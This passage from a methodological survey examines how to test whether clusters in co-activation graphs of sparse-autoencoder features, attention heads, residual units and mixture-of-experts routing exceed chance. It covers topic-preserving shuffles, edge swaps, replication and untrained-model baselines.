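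A shuffle within topics reproduces both communities. It moves each feature's activations to random tokens of the same topic, so features of the same kind still share about 505 tokens, and the random graphs also have a modularity of 0.5. The mixture of topics in the corpus therefore explains the communities completely. The researcher can also calculate the expected count directly, as

Σ nᵢₜnⱼₜ / Nₜ

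where the sum runs over the topics, Nₜ is the number of tokens in topic t, and nᵢₜ and nⱼₜ are the two features' firing counts there.

Masuda and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics. If the activity of two genes depends on temperature and the samples come from places with different temperatures, the genes will appear related even if neither affects the other.

The two groups in the example are still meaningful, since one contains code features and the other recipe features. But a researcher could have found them without a graph, by comparing firing rates in the two topics. The edges add no evidence that the features in a group work together.

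With narrower topics, the null model reproduces more of the co-activation. If the researcher divides the code into programming languages, a shuffle within languages will also reproduce any group of Python features. If each topic were a single token, nothing could be shuffled and no cluster could be significant. The researcher should therefore choose topics based on which explanations the test is meant to rule out, and do so before looking at the clusters.

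### A graph for each context

Pooling can also hide a relation. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of tokens in every context. They always fire together in code, which makes up 5% of the corpus, and fire independently elsewhere. Their phi coefficient is 1 in code but only 0.05 in the whole corpus, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove the edge.

Building a separate graph for each context solves this problem but leaves less data for each graph. In 5,000 tokens of code, chance correlations between two features have a standard deviation of 0.014 if the tokens are independent, and 0.044 if each feature's activations have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. Two graphs will therefore differ even if the underlying relations are the same. To test whether a difference exceeds chance, the researcher can shuffle the context labels among whole documents, keeping each document's tokens together.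 Geneticists make similar comparisons, for example between patients and healthy people, and call the result differential co-expression.

A multilayer graph is a compromise between separate graphs and a pooled one. It has one layer per context and a copy of every feature in each layer. Sarzynska and colleagues used such a graph for their dengue data, with one layer per time window. Apart from a constant factor, its modularity is

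Σ (weight inside communities − expected weight) + ω × (number of linked copies that share a community)

where the sum runs over the layers, and each layer has its own expected weight. If ω is 0, the search treats the layers separately. If ω is very large, each feature stays in the same community in every layer. In between, the "mercury" feature mentioned earlier could join a different community in astronomy texts than in chemistry texts. Sarzynska and colleagues linked each copy only to those in neighbouring time windows. Contexts such as code and French have no natural order, so a researcher would usually link the copies in all layers.

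In the code and recipes example, neither layer would contain real communities, because the features are independent within each topic. The search would still return some, and ω would make them look consistent across layers. The search therefore has to be repeated on every random version of the null model, with the same ω. To test whether communities recur across layers, the researcher can relabel the features at random in each layer, which keeps each layer's graph intact but removes any correspondence between layers.

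### Graphs that change along a text

A temporal graph is a multilayer graph whose layers follow each other in time, such as successive windows of a long document. Mengiste and Battaglia (2026), in *Dynamic Functional Connectivity Resolves Brain Integration—Segregation Trade-off Under Costly Links*, built such graphs from brain scans and compared them with several null models. Three of these could also be useful for features:

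- Shuffling the order of the graphs keeps each graph intact. It tests whether edges and clusters last longer than they would if the graphs came in random order.
- Switching each edge on and off independently, at its observed average rate, keeps the pooled graph on average. It tests whether the edges of a cluster appear at the same time.
- Replacing each graph with a random one of the same average degree tests whether the edges have any structure beyond their number.

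The brain graphs kept more of their edges from one moment to the next than the more random versions did, and had more local clustering. But some of this continuity comes from the method, because each window covered 20 measurements and started one measurement after the previous window, so neighbouring windows shared 95% of their data. The edges would also change over time even if the true correlations were constant, because a correlation based on 20 independent measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

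A null model with constant correlations accounts for both effects. *Putting the “dynamic” back into dynamic functional connectivity* uses phase randomisation to remove changes over time from brain data. Applying the same random phase shifts to every series preserves the autocorrelations and the correlations between series. The researcher then divides the artificial series into the same windows as the real data and checks whether the real graphs change more than the artificial ones. For sparse features, this method has the same problem as before with the distribution of values.

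### Replication on a second corpus

Clusters found in one corpus can be tested on another. The researcher scores the same groups of features on the new text without searching again, so the test needs no correction for a search. The two corpora should share no documents. If the researcher split one corpus by assigning individual tokens at random, neighbouring tokens would fall in different halves, and chance patterns would seem to replicate. Replication can fail even with separate samples. Masuda and colleagues report that networks of psychiatric symptoms reproduce poorly from one group of people to another, probably in part because the symptoms are hard to measure accurately.

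Successful replication does not rule out topics as the explanation, because the two communities in the example would reappear in any corpus that is half code and half recipes. Testing on a different mixture is more informative. If code made up 90% of the text, the phi coefficient between two code features would fall from 0.039 to 0.009, while that between two recipe features would remain 0.039. In a corpus of code alone, both coefficients would be 0, but features that fire together within code would still be associated.

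## What has been tested for SAE features

Several research groups have built co-activation graphs from SAE features and found clusters that look meaningful. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared such clusters with those in degree-preserving random graphs or in graphs rebuilt from random activation tables. Researchers have instead tested related claims, for example that two features fire together more often than chance predicts, or that features in the same cluster have similar directions. These tests rule out only some of the ways such clusters could arise by chance.

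### The first graphs, from 2024

Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. For each pair of features, they compared the rate at which both fired on the same token with the product of their individual firing rates, which is the rate expected if the features were independent. The observed rates varied more than the expected ones. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and some did so more often. They concluded that most features are independent but that a small fraction form clusters.

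This comparison accounts for how common each feature is, but not for chance variation. In the sample of about 2 million tokens, two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would fire together twice on average, but about 13% of such pairs would never fire together and 6% would do so at least five times. The observed rates would therefore vary more than the expected ones even if all features were independent. The number of active features also differs between tokens in these SAEs, so unrelated features fire together at a higher rate than the product of their individual rates.

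The clusters became smaller and fewer as the SAEs grew, which Clarke and colleagues attribute to finer features firing more independently. Part of this trend may come from their cap of 200 features per cluster, which is 26% of the smallest SAE but only 0.4% of the largest. Clustering random activation tables for each SAE would show how much the clusters shrink with SAE size even when the features are unrelated.

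The best evidence for individual clusters comes from their content. One cluster in Gemma 2 2B contains features for "one of", "some of" and "all of", plus a hub that is active alongside all of them. When the features for "some of" and "all of" fire together, the text ranges from "many of" to "almost all of", depending on which feature is stronger. A chance grouping would be unlikely to show such an orderly pattern. But this is a selected example, so it doesn't show how many of the other clusters are real.

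Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) linked features across layers in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They used one SAE with 24,576 features for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. They computed four similarity measures, including Jaccard and Pearson correlation, for all 6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers. They then searched for communities by maximising modularity with the Louvain algorithm and with Leiden, a later version of Louvain that guarantees connected communities.

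Many of the simpler communities were chains of nearly identical features, one per layer, such as a series of features for panic and fear. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so chains like these are expected. One larger community contained features for C++, and another combined features for two unrelated names, Allen and Adams.

Balcells and colleagues did not compare the communities with random graphs. Modularity has a built-in null model, but it does not suit their graph because it allows edges between any two layers, while their graph has edges only between neighbouring ones. If each pair of neighbouring layers has the same number of edges, the formula kᵢkⱼ/2m places about 83% of the expected edges where the graph cannot have any. Cutting the 12 layers into three blocks of four consecutive layers would then give a modularity of 0.48, whichever features the edges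 join. A fair test would compare the communities with those in graphs randomized by edge swaps that preserve the number of edges between each pair of layers.

They warn that a correlation may be spurious if it rests on fewer than about ten co-activations. This warning applies to most of the graph. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs had ten or fewer co-activations in the 10 million tokens.

### Clusters and the directions of features

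The most prominent significance test for SAE clusters comes from Li, Michaud and colleagues. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B, took up to four windows of 256 tokens from each, and recorded which of the 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each window. They then grouped the features with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix to divide the features into a chosen number of groups.

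With two groups of features, called lobes, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer texts such as scientific papers.

Their question was whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in the SAE's dictionary. The null hypothesis was that features that often fire together are spread uniformly through the space of activations. They tested it in two ways:

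- They clustered the features a second time, using only the angles between their directions, and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. For the comparison with chance, they shuffled the labels of the second clustering among the features. The observed agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average.
- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, using 80% of the features for training and the rest for testing. For the comparison with chance, they replaced the directions with random ones. The observed accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher.

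Of the five similarity measures tested, the phi coefficient gave the best match. This result was consistent with a more direct check, in which pairs of features with similar directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, although the difference was smaller in the model's first layer.

Li, Michaud and colleagues conclude that the lobes "are real and not a statistical fluke". The tests rule out one important chance explanation, that the lobes only reflect noise in the co-activation counts. Lobes produced by such noise would not match the feature directions, which come from the SAE's training and not from those counts.

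The number of standard deviations above chance is a poor measure of how close the match is, because agreement after shuffling the labels hardly varies when there are 16,000 features. The measure of agreement was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 on average for unrelated clusterings and 1 for identical ones. For two clusterings that each split the features into equal halves, the standard deviation of this score after shuffling is about 0.00006. A score of 0.06 would therefore be more than 900 standard deviations above chance, although the two clusterings would agree on only about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

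Neither test shows that the co-activation graph is more clustered than a random graph with the same degrees. Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and the comparison with chance does not repeat the clustering on a random co-activation graph. If the features varied gradually from technical to conversational, splitting that range in half would also give two groups that match the directions.

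Frequency could also explain part of the match. If common features tend to have similar directions and also end up in the same lobe, the two clusterings will agree for that reason. Shuffling labels only among features of similar frequency would test for this, but shuffling among all features does not, because it also removes the link between frequency and lobe.

The lobes may also reflect only differences in topic, with some features firing more often in code and others in prose, as in the previous section's example of code and recipes. This explanation fits how Li, Michaud and colleagues describe the lobes. The Pile records the source of every document, and they named each lobe by checking which sources activated it most.

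### Permutation tests for edges

Other studies test the edges of the graph before they search it for communities. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) does this for two models trained on gene activity in single cells. It bases edges on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the observed co-activation rate divided by the rate expected under independence. It keeps an edge only if its PMI exceeds a threshold set by random permutations, at p < 0.001, and then uses the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities.

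Each position in the data has exactly 32 active features, so uneven row totals cannot distort the test. The permutations rule out frequency and random scatter as explanations for most individual edges. But with 4 million positions, a pair can pass with a phi coefficient of only about 0.0015.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a stricter condition for drawing an edge between two features. They must still be related after accounting for all the other features, as with partial correlation.

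The method estimates this with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. For each feature i, it predicts the activation xᵢ from those of candidate neighbours by choosing coefficients β that minimise

Σ (xᵢ − Σ βⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The first sum runs over tokens and the others over candidates. The penalty λ removes candidates that add little to the prediction by setting their coefficients to zero, and the remaining candidates become the feature's neighbours.

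An early experiment with this approach used an SAE with about 131,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages:

1. Find candidate neighbours for each feature by correlation, and keep the strongest.
2. Run LASSO for each feature, and draw an edge only if both features select each other.
3. Repeat these steps on 30 random samples of text.
4. For each sample, run the same steps on a copy in which every feature's activations are shuffled separately.
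5. Compare how many edges recur across the real samples and across the shuffled ones.

| Samples in which an edge appears | Observed edges | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
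| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0% |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Shuffled data give nearly as many edges as real data, so a single sample is almost useless for telling real edges from chance ones. Requiring an edge to appear twice removes 99% of the edges in the shuffled data but keeps more than a quarter of those in the real data.

These error rates apply to edges, not to communities. On average 3.5% of edges are false, but a community could have a far higher share if the false edges are concentrated on certain features. The table suggests that they are, because 1,981 chance edges appeared in more than one sample. Only about two would have done so if chance edges fell evenly on all 8.6 billion pairs of features.

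The 302 edges that appeared in all 30 samples joined 227 features. The largest connected piece had 98 features (43%), and a few smaller pieces had a clear grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "has been". Many of the smallest pieces consisted of near-duplicate features. A random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges, in which all features are treated alike, would usually be less fragmented, with about 90% of its nodes in one piece. Double-edge swaps would show whether the features' degrees explain the difference.

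The graph of 57,047 edges has an average degree of only 0.87, and random graphs with an average degree below 1 consist of many small, separate pieces. Small separate modules would therefore not be surprising in this graph, even though most of its edges are reliable.

Shuffling each feature separately also removes shared topics, persistence and differences in how many features are active per token, so any of these could produce a significant edge. LASSO reduces the problem if other features track the topic, because the regression can attribute the shared activity to them. Repeating the analysis on 30 samples does not help, because they all come from the same corpus and contain the same mixture of topics.

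The conference paper adds a second corpus, biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It reports that neither similar directions nor raw correlations explain the graphs well, and that part of the graphs' structure is shared between the two corpora and part is specific to one. The shared part is unlikely to be an accident of one text collection. The corpus-specific part is harder to interpret, because a feature that rarely fires in one corpus may have too little data there to form an edge. Shuffling whole documents between the corpora would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

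LASSO assumes that each activation is roughly a weighted sum of others, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) instead reduces each feature to active or inactive and fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives a pattern of activity s a probability proportional to

exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ )

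where sᵢ is the state of feature i, hᵢ reflects how often it fires, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between features i and j. Among all models that match the observed firing rates and co-activation rates, this one is the most random. A coupling of zero means that two features are independent once the states of all the others are known. The couplings can therefore group features that jointly represent a concept with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays. But couplings estimated from a finite text are rarely exactly zero, so a researcher still needs a null model to decide which ones to keep.

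### Clusters that match outside labels

Winnicki and colleagues checked their graph against the chapters of a biology textbook. They selected biology-related features from SAEs for layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model, using textbooks on world history and geology to filter out generic features. In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the edge weight joined features with the same main chapter. The share fell to 23% when they counted co-activation by chapter instead of by sentence.

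Winnicki and colleagues had no random graphs for comparison, and a high share is less surprising than it seems. As with the code and recipe features, sharing a chapter is enough to produce such edges, even if the features fire independently within it. The selection also favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, as they acknowledge. Shuffling each feature's activations among the sentences of a chapter would show whether the graph reflects anything beyond chapter membership.

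Some researchers use clusters as a tool without testing them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups SAE features to analyse a language model's training data. It keeps the 1% of feature pairs with the highest normalised mutual information, runs the Leiden algorithm and discards clusters with fewer than four features, which leaves 814. Running the same steps on random activation tables would show how many clusters of at least four features to expect by chance.

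Mutual information also doesn't distinguish features that occur together from features that exclude each other. If two features are each active in half of the samples but never in the same one, they get the maximum score of 1, as do two features that are always active together. The effect is small for rare features, but common features that exclude each other could end up in one cluster.

### What interventions add

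Researchers can also test a cluster by changing it and observing what the model does, as Deng and colleagues did with their China and Nigeria features. The correlations behind those groups were weak evidence, but changing the groups did change the model's answer.

Features of the same layer cannot affect each other on a given token, because the SAE computes all of them from the same activations. An edge between them in a co-activation graph is therefore never a direct causal link, however low its p-value. An intervention, unlike a significance test on the graph, shows whether the features affect later layers and the output.

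A feature can influence features in later layers, so researchers can test individual edges between layers. For each pair of neighbouring layers, Balcells and colleagues sorted pairs of features into ten bands of similarity and sampled ten pairs from each band. They then switched off the earlier feature in each sampled pair and measured the change in the later one. The average effect rose with all four measures of similarity, though the relation was weak, especially for Jaccard, so high similarity makes a causal link more likely without guaranteeing one.

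Switching off single features can also miss real effects. Balcells and colleagues point out that if two features carry the same information, removing one changes little because the other remains. For example, removing either feature might lower the model's score for the correct answer by 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 2. Only an intervention on the whole group reveals this joint effect.

But a group can have a large effect without being a real cluster. If one feature for China strongly affects the answer, any group that contains it will pass the test, even if the other members are irrelevant. Removing members one at a time would reveal this, unless the members are redundant. A significant effect also does not show that the clustering algorithm drew the boundary correctly, or that the other clusters it returned are equally good.

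An intervention therefore needs its own null model. The researcher could draw 99 random groups with the same number of features and similar firing rates and activation strengths, and switch off each group on the same prompts. If none has as large an effect as the real group, the p-value is 0.01, by the same formula as for random graphs. Some of the random groups should consist of features that are active on those prompts. Otherwise the test may show only that active features matter more than inactive ones. If the researcher picked the best of many clusters, the comparison must repeat that selection with the random groups.

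A real cluster can also have no visible effect, for example if the prompts do not require the information it carries. Interventions and random graphs test separate claims, and a cluster can pass either test without passing the other.

### The null model that is missing

For attention heads, Li, Han and colleagues rewired the co-activation graph by double-edge swaps and repeated the Louvain search on each random version. *ISBC* (2026) describes the closest equivalent test for features but does not run it. The ISBC method converts text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise documents, into short codes with a few bits set to 1 and the rest to 0. A graph linking bits that were often 1 together had 43 edges, and the Leiden algorithm divided it into three communities.

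The three communities stayed the same when the resolution parameter γ changed from 1 to 0.75 or 1.25, but there were two at 0.5 and four at 1.5. This is reassuring, though a random graph's communities might be just as stable. The paper calls its graph descriptive and notes that a test of individual pairs would need random data that preserve both the activity of each document and the frequency of each bit. Curveball preserves both, as they are the row and column totals.

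Such a test matters more for short codes than for large dictionaries. If exactly 4 of 16 bits were 1 in every document, two otherwise unrelated bits would be 1 together 20% less often than independence predicts, because each bit set to 1 leaves fewer places for the others. Their phi coefficient would be about −0.07. Eight pairs of bits within the communities had coefficients between −0.08 and −0.016, and this effect could account for values of this size.

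The test should be computationally feasible for SAE features, even with 999 random tables to produce and cluster. The data of Li, Michaud and colleagues has at most 200,000 windows and 16,000 features, so one matrix product XᵀX takes about 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly a second on a current data-centre GPU. Keeping the strongest 1% of pairs leaves about 1.3 million edges, which the Louvain algorithm can cluster quickly.

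Curveball alone would probably give a significant result, because the Pile mixes code, dialogue and scientific papers. Since the source of every document is known, a researcher could also shuffle each feature's activations among windows from the same source. If the real graph were still more modular than the shuffled ones, the mixture of sources could not fully explain its clusters.

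## What has been tested for heads, units, experts and weights

Researchers have also searched for clusters among a model's parts, such as its neurons, attention heads and experts. Several of these studies compare their clusters with chance, but they use different null models and so test different hypotheses.

### Shuffled weights

The earliest of these tests used weights instead of activations. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) studies small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, after pruning 90% of their weights. Its graph links neurons in neighbouring layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two neurons.

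The paper scores a partition by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, this takes the share of the group's total edge weight that leads out of the group, and then adds up the shares:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total weight of the group's neurons)

A lower n-cut means clearer clusters. With four groups, an n-cut of 2 means that, on average, half of a group's connection weight goes to other groups.

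For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and repeated the clustering on every shuffled network. They trained ten networks for each row below, using images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), or animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Dropout randomly switches neurons off during training.

| Images | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
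|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Most of the networks passed, but the differences were modest. For Fashion-MNIST with dropout, an average of 43% of a group's weight led out of the group, compared with 50% after shuffling. For CIFAR-10 without dropout, five of the ten networks had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles.

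A second null model shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the wiring. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks tested this way were still more clusterable than their shuffles. Those shuffles were more clusterable than shuffles of all the weights, so both the wiring and the placement of the weights contributed to clusterability. Bertamini and colleagues separate the same two effects in connectomes.

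Neither shuffle keeps each neuron's total weight. The first layer joins 784 pixels to 256 neurons, so pruning 90% of its weights leaves an average of about 26 edges per pixel. Pixels at the border of an MNIST image are almost always black, so a trained network probably keeps few of their weights, but the full shuffle gives every pixel about 26. The second shuffle keeps each neuron's number of edges but not their total weight. A trained network could therefore differ from its shuffles because some neurons have much more total weight than others, even if the neurons don't form groups. To rule this out, a researcher could swap edges within each pair of neighbouring layers and then adjust the weights to match each neuron's original total.

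The paper also tested whether training alone produces clusters. When the images and labels were random and too numerous to memorise, none of 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, the ten networks without dropout memorised every label, and each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Clusters therefore appeared when the networks learned something, even arbitrary labels.

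Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) replaced this paper with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which uses 12 groups and 50 shuffles for most networks. They distinguish absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, from relative clusterability, which compares the n-cut with those of the shuffles. Most trained networks had a lower n-cut than newly initialised ones, but many did not have a lower n-cut than their shuffles.

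A training penalty on the absolute size of the weights lowered the n-cut of small convolutional networks, but not relative to their shuffles. The penalty leaves a few large weights among many small ones, and such uneven weights can form clusters even when arranged at random. Results for a mid-sized convolutional network on CIFAR-10 were also mixed. All six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, were more clusterable than their shuffles.

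### Heads with known relations

Li and colleagues build a graph of correlated attention heads in *Transformer Connectomics* and describe four null models: phase randomisation of the heads' activity, double-edge swaps on the graph, a shuffle of heads within each layer for a separate graph based on weights, and a shuffle of published labels. The paper gives no result for the double-edge swaps.

Such a result might not have been informative. The graph connects every two heads whose correlation is positive, so it is probably dense. If half of all pairs had edges, about 75% of proposed swaps would fail, according to the formula of Dutta and colleagues. The result would also depend heavily on how the swaps reassigned the weights.

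Their main tests instead compare communities with known relations between heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads of each layer form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share the weights that compute their keys and values. Before collecting the data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would tend to fall in the same community. They measured purity, the share of a group's heads that fall in the group's most common community, and compared it with purity after shuffling heads within each layer.

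The average purity was 0.795, while the shuffles averaged 0.685 with a standard deviation of 0.007. None of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.795. On average, about 3.2 of the four heads in a group shared a community, compared with 2.7 by chance. The chance level is high partly because heads in the same layer tend to be active together, and the shuffle keeps this effect.

Li and colleagues did not need to repeat the community search for this test, because the search did not use the groups. But the test only shows that the communities agree with the groups. It does not compare the strength of the communities with that of communities in random graphs, or show that the model learned this organisation. In an untrained model, each head spreads its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens. Four heads that share values would therefore average the same values, and their activity would probably correlate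 before any training.

The second test used GPT-2 Small and a circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified by intervention. After a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the circuit helps the model continue with "Mary". Its heads have seven roles. Li and colleagues used purity and normalised mutual information (NMI) to measure how well the communities matched these roles. NMI is 1 if two groupings are identical and 0 if neither gives any information about the other.

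| Measure | Trained model | Trained model, roles shuffled | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Purity | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The ranges cover two ways of measuring correlation, with and without removing the size of the residual stream. All four results were significant against the shuffled roles, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006. The shuffled roles are a fairer comparison for NMI than the untrained model, because NMI is rarely zero for unrelated groupings of a small number of heads, and its chance level depends on the number and sizes of the communities, which can differ between the trained and untrained models.

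The roles may match the communities partly because of depth. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, are mainly in layers 5 to 7 of GPT-2 Small, while the heads that supply the name are around layers 9 and 10. A partition that just cut the model into blocks of layers would also match the roles to some extent. The GPT-2 shuffle did not control for depth because it moved roles among all 26 heads, whereas the Llama shuffle stayed within layers.

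### The untrained baseline

The untrained model in the table has the same architecture as GPT-2 Small but random weights. Li and colleagues ran both models on the same text and analysed them the same way, so any systematic difference between them must come from the learned weights. Modularity was 0.176 for the trained model and 0.008 for the untrained one.

These values are probably ordinary modularity, with the resolution parameter γ equal to 1. Li and colleagues say they tried 16 values of γ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the partition with the highest Q(γ). But that rule favours the lowest γ, and at γ = 0.5 every graph can score at least 0.5, as explained earlier. Both reported values are far lower, so they are unlikely to be the highest Q(γ).

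The 21-fold difference suggests that training made the graph more modular, but it does not show that the trained graph is more modular than chance. If nearly all heads in the untrained model have similar correlations with each other, no partition can have a modularity much above 0. A random graph is less uniform, because some pairs have edges and others do not. The formula of Guimerà and colleagues implies that a random graph of 144 heads in which half of all pairs have edges can be partitioned with a modularity of about 0.08. The untrained model is therefore a weaker baseline than such a graph, although the trained model's 0.176 would exceed both.

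The two baselines rule out different explanations:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score in the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired graph | Every head's degree | Structure that the degrees do not explain |
| Untrained model | Architecture, text and method of analysis | Structure that training produced |

A graph's modularity can exceed one baseline and not the other. If an architecture forces certain heads to be active together, the untrained model will have the same clusters, and both models' graphs will be more modular than their rewired versions. Conversely, training could turn a few heads into hubs, which might change the modularity compared with the untrained model even if the heads' degrees account for all of it.

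A single untrained model also cannot provide a significant p-value, because the formula (b + 1)/(R + 1) gives at least 1/2 with one random version. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random initialisations. These need no training, so they take little compute for small models.

### Communities in an untrained model

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found that some properties of communities exist before training. They studied units, the individual numbers in the residual stream, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, they compared the untrained model with two later stages of training. They linked each unit to the 20 units it correlated with most strongly, positively or negatively, on the last tokens of 1,000 texts. A version of the Leiden algorithm that handles negative edges then found between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

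They compared these communities with each layer's Jacobian, a table of how small changes in each input unit affect each output unit. If raising input unit 7 by 0.01 raises output unit 12 by 0.002, the entry for that pair is 0.2. The Jacobian of an OLMo layer has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

The test asks how much of this table remains after averaging over communities. Suppose a layer has only four units and this Jacobian:

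| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The squares of the entries add up to 20. If units 1 and 2 form one community and units 3 and 4 another, averaging replaces the eight non-zero entries by 1.5 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The squares then add up to 18, so the communities capture 90% of the table. Grouping unit 1 with 3 and unit 2 with 4 would capture only 50%.

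Fernando and Guitchounts compared the share captured by the observed communities with the shares for 100 random partitions into groups of the same sizes. In the untrained OLMo, the observed share was significantly higher in all 32 layers, with a median z-score of 19.2, the largest effect in any model or training stage they tested. They conclude that the architecture alone can make communities informative about the Jacobian and recommend that studies of activation graphs include an untrained baseline whenever possible.

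The skip connection, which copies a layer's input into its output, could account for much of this result. An untrained layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so its Jacobian is close to a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Neighbouring layers then have similar activations and therefore similar communities. Twenty equal-sized communities in such a layer would capture 20/4,096, or 0.5%, of the Jacobian if they were identical in its input and output, but only about 0.03% if the two sets were unrelated. The observed communities would therefore have a large advantage over random partitions if those were drawn independently for the input and output.

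The communities could match the Jacobian better than random groups do even if they were only noise. Keeping each unit's 20 strongest correlations creates edges between unrelated units too, and these chance correlations would persist from layer to layer because neighbouring layers carry almost the same activations from the same texts.

This result is compatible with the very low modularity of the untrained GPT-2. Modularity measures how strongly a graph divides into groups, while the Jacobian test checks whether a particular division matches something else. Even a graph with a modularity of 0.008 has a best partition, which can match another property of the model far better than random partitions do. The studies also use different nodes, 144 heads in one and 4,096 units in the other.

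A second measure did depend on training. Fernando and Guitchounts used the participation coefficient, which is 0 for a unit whose edges all lead to one community and 0.5 for one whose edge weight is split evenly between two. They compared how much changing a unit affected the layer's output for the 10% of units with the highest coefficients and the 10% with the lowest.

In the untrained OLMo, the effect of units that bridge communities did not differ significantly in any layer. These units had a larger effect in 14 of 32 layers after 471,000 training steps and in 24 after 1.41 million, but the typical difference was still small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Gemma, bridging units had a larger effect in 4 of 42 layers and a smaller one in 13.

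The number of significant layers also depends on the clustering method. For the fully trained OLMo, three other methods gave 4, 8 and 12 layers instead of 24. But all four methods gave none for the untrained model, so the conclusion that training produced this relation holds with any of them.

### Agreement across seeds

Many clustering algorithms make random choices, so researchers often repeat them with different seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. Wang did this for the graph of 133 GPT-2 heads mentioned earlier. This graph uses the model's weights and no activations, and it links two heads if the later one reads the earlier one's output much more strongly than is typical for heads the same number of layers apart.

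The Louvain algorithm found five communities with a modularity of 0.283. Over ten seeds, the modularity ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. Wang compared the first partition with the other nine by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.84, and its lowest value was 0.67. The five induction heads were in the same community every time.

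Wang used null models to select the edges, but did not test the modularity of 0.283 against random graphs. The formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives a maximum modularity of about 0.27 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 edges. The formula is only a rough guide here, since Wang's graph has hubs and weighted edges, but a modularity this close to the chance value is not evidence of communities on its own.

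The agreement between seeds is more encouraging, but Wang did not measure how much the seeds would agree on rewired graphs. All ten runs also used the same graph and varied only the algorithm's randomness, so they cannot show how the communities would change with a different rule for selecting edges.

Each community also spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the communities are not simply blocks of neighbouring layers. This is probably in part because Wang compared each pair of heads only with pairs the same distance apart.

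### Communities of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain alternative subnetworks called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) linked experts by how often the router chose them for the same token. They kept the strongest 10% of edges in each layer and ran the Louvain algorithm to find communities. They wanted to see whether further training preserves the original model's communities.

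The choice of null model matters for such graphs. Moonlight-16B-A3B, their main model, sends each token to exactly 6 of 64 experts. If all experts were equally popular and otherwise unrelated, any two would be active together about 15% less often than independence predicts, for the same reason as the bits of the short codes in the previous section. The edges are also raw co-activation rates, so experts can become hubs just because they are popular. Using Curveball as the null model would account for both effects.

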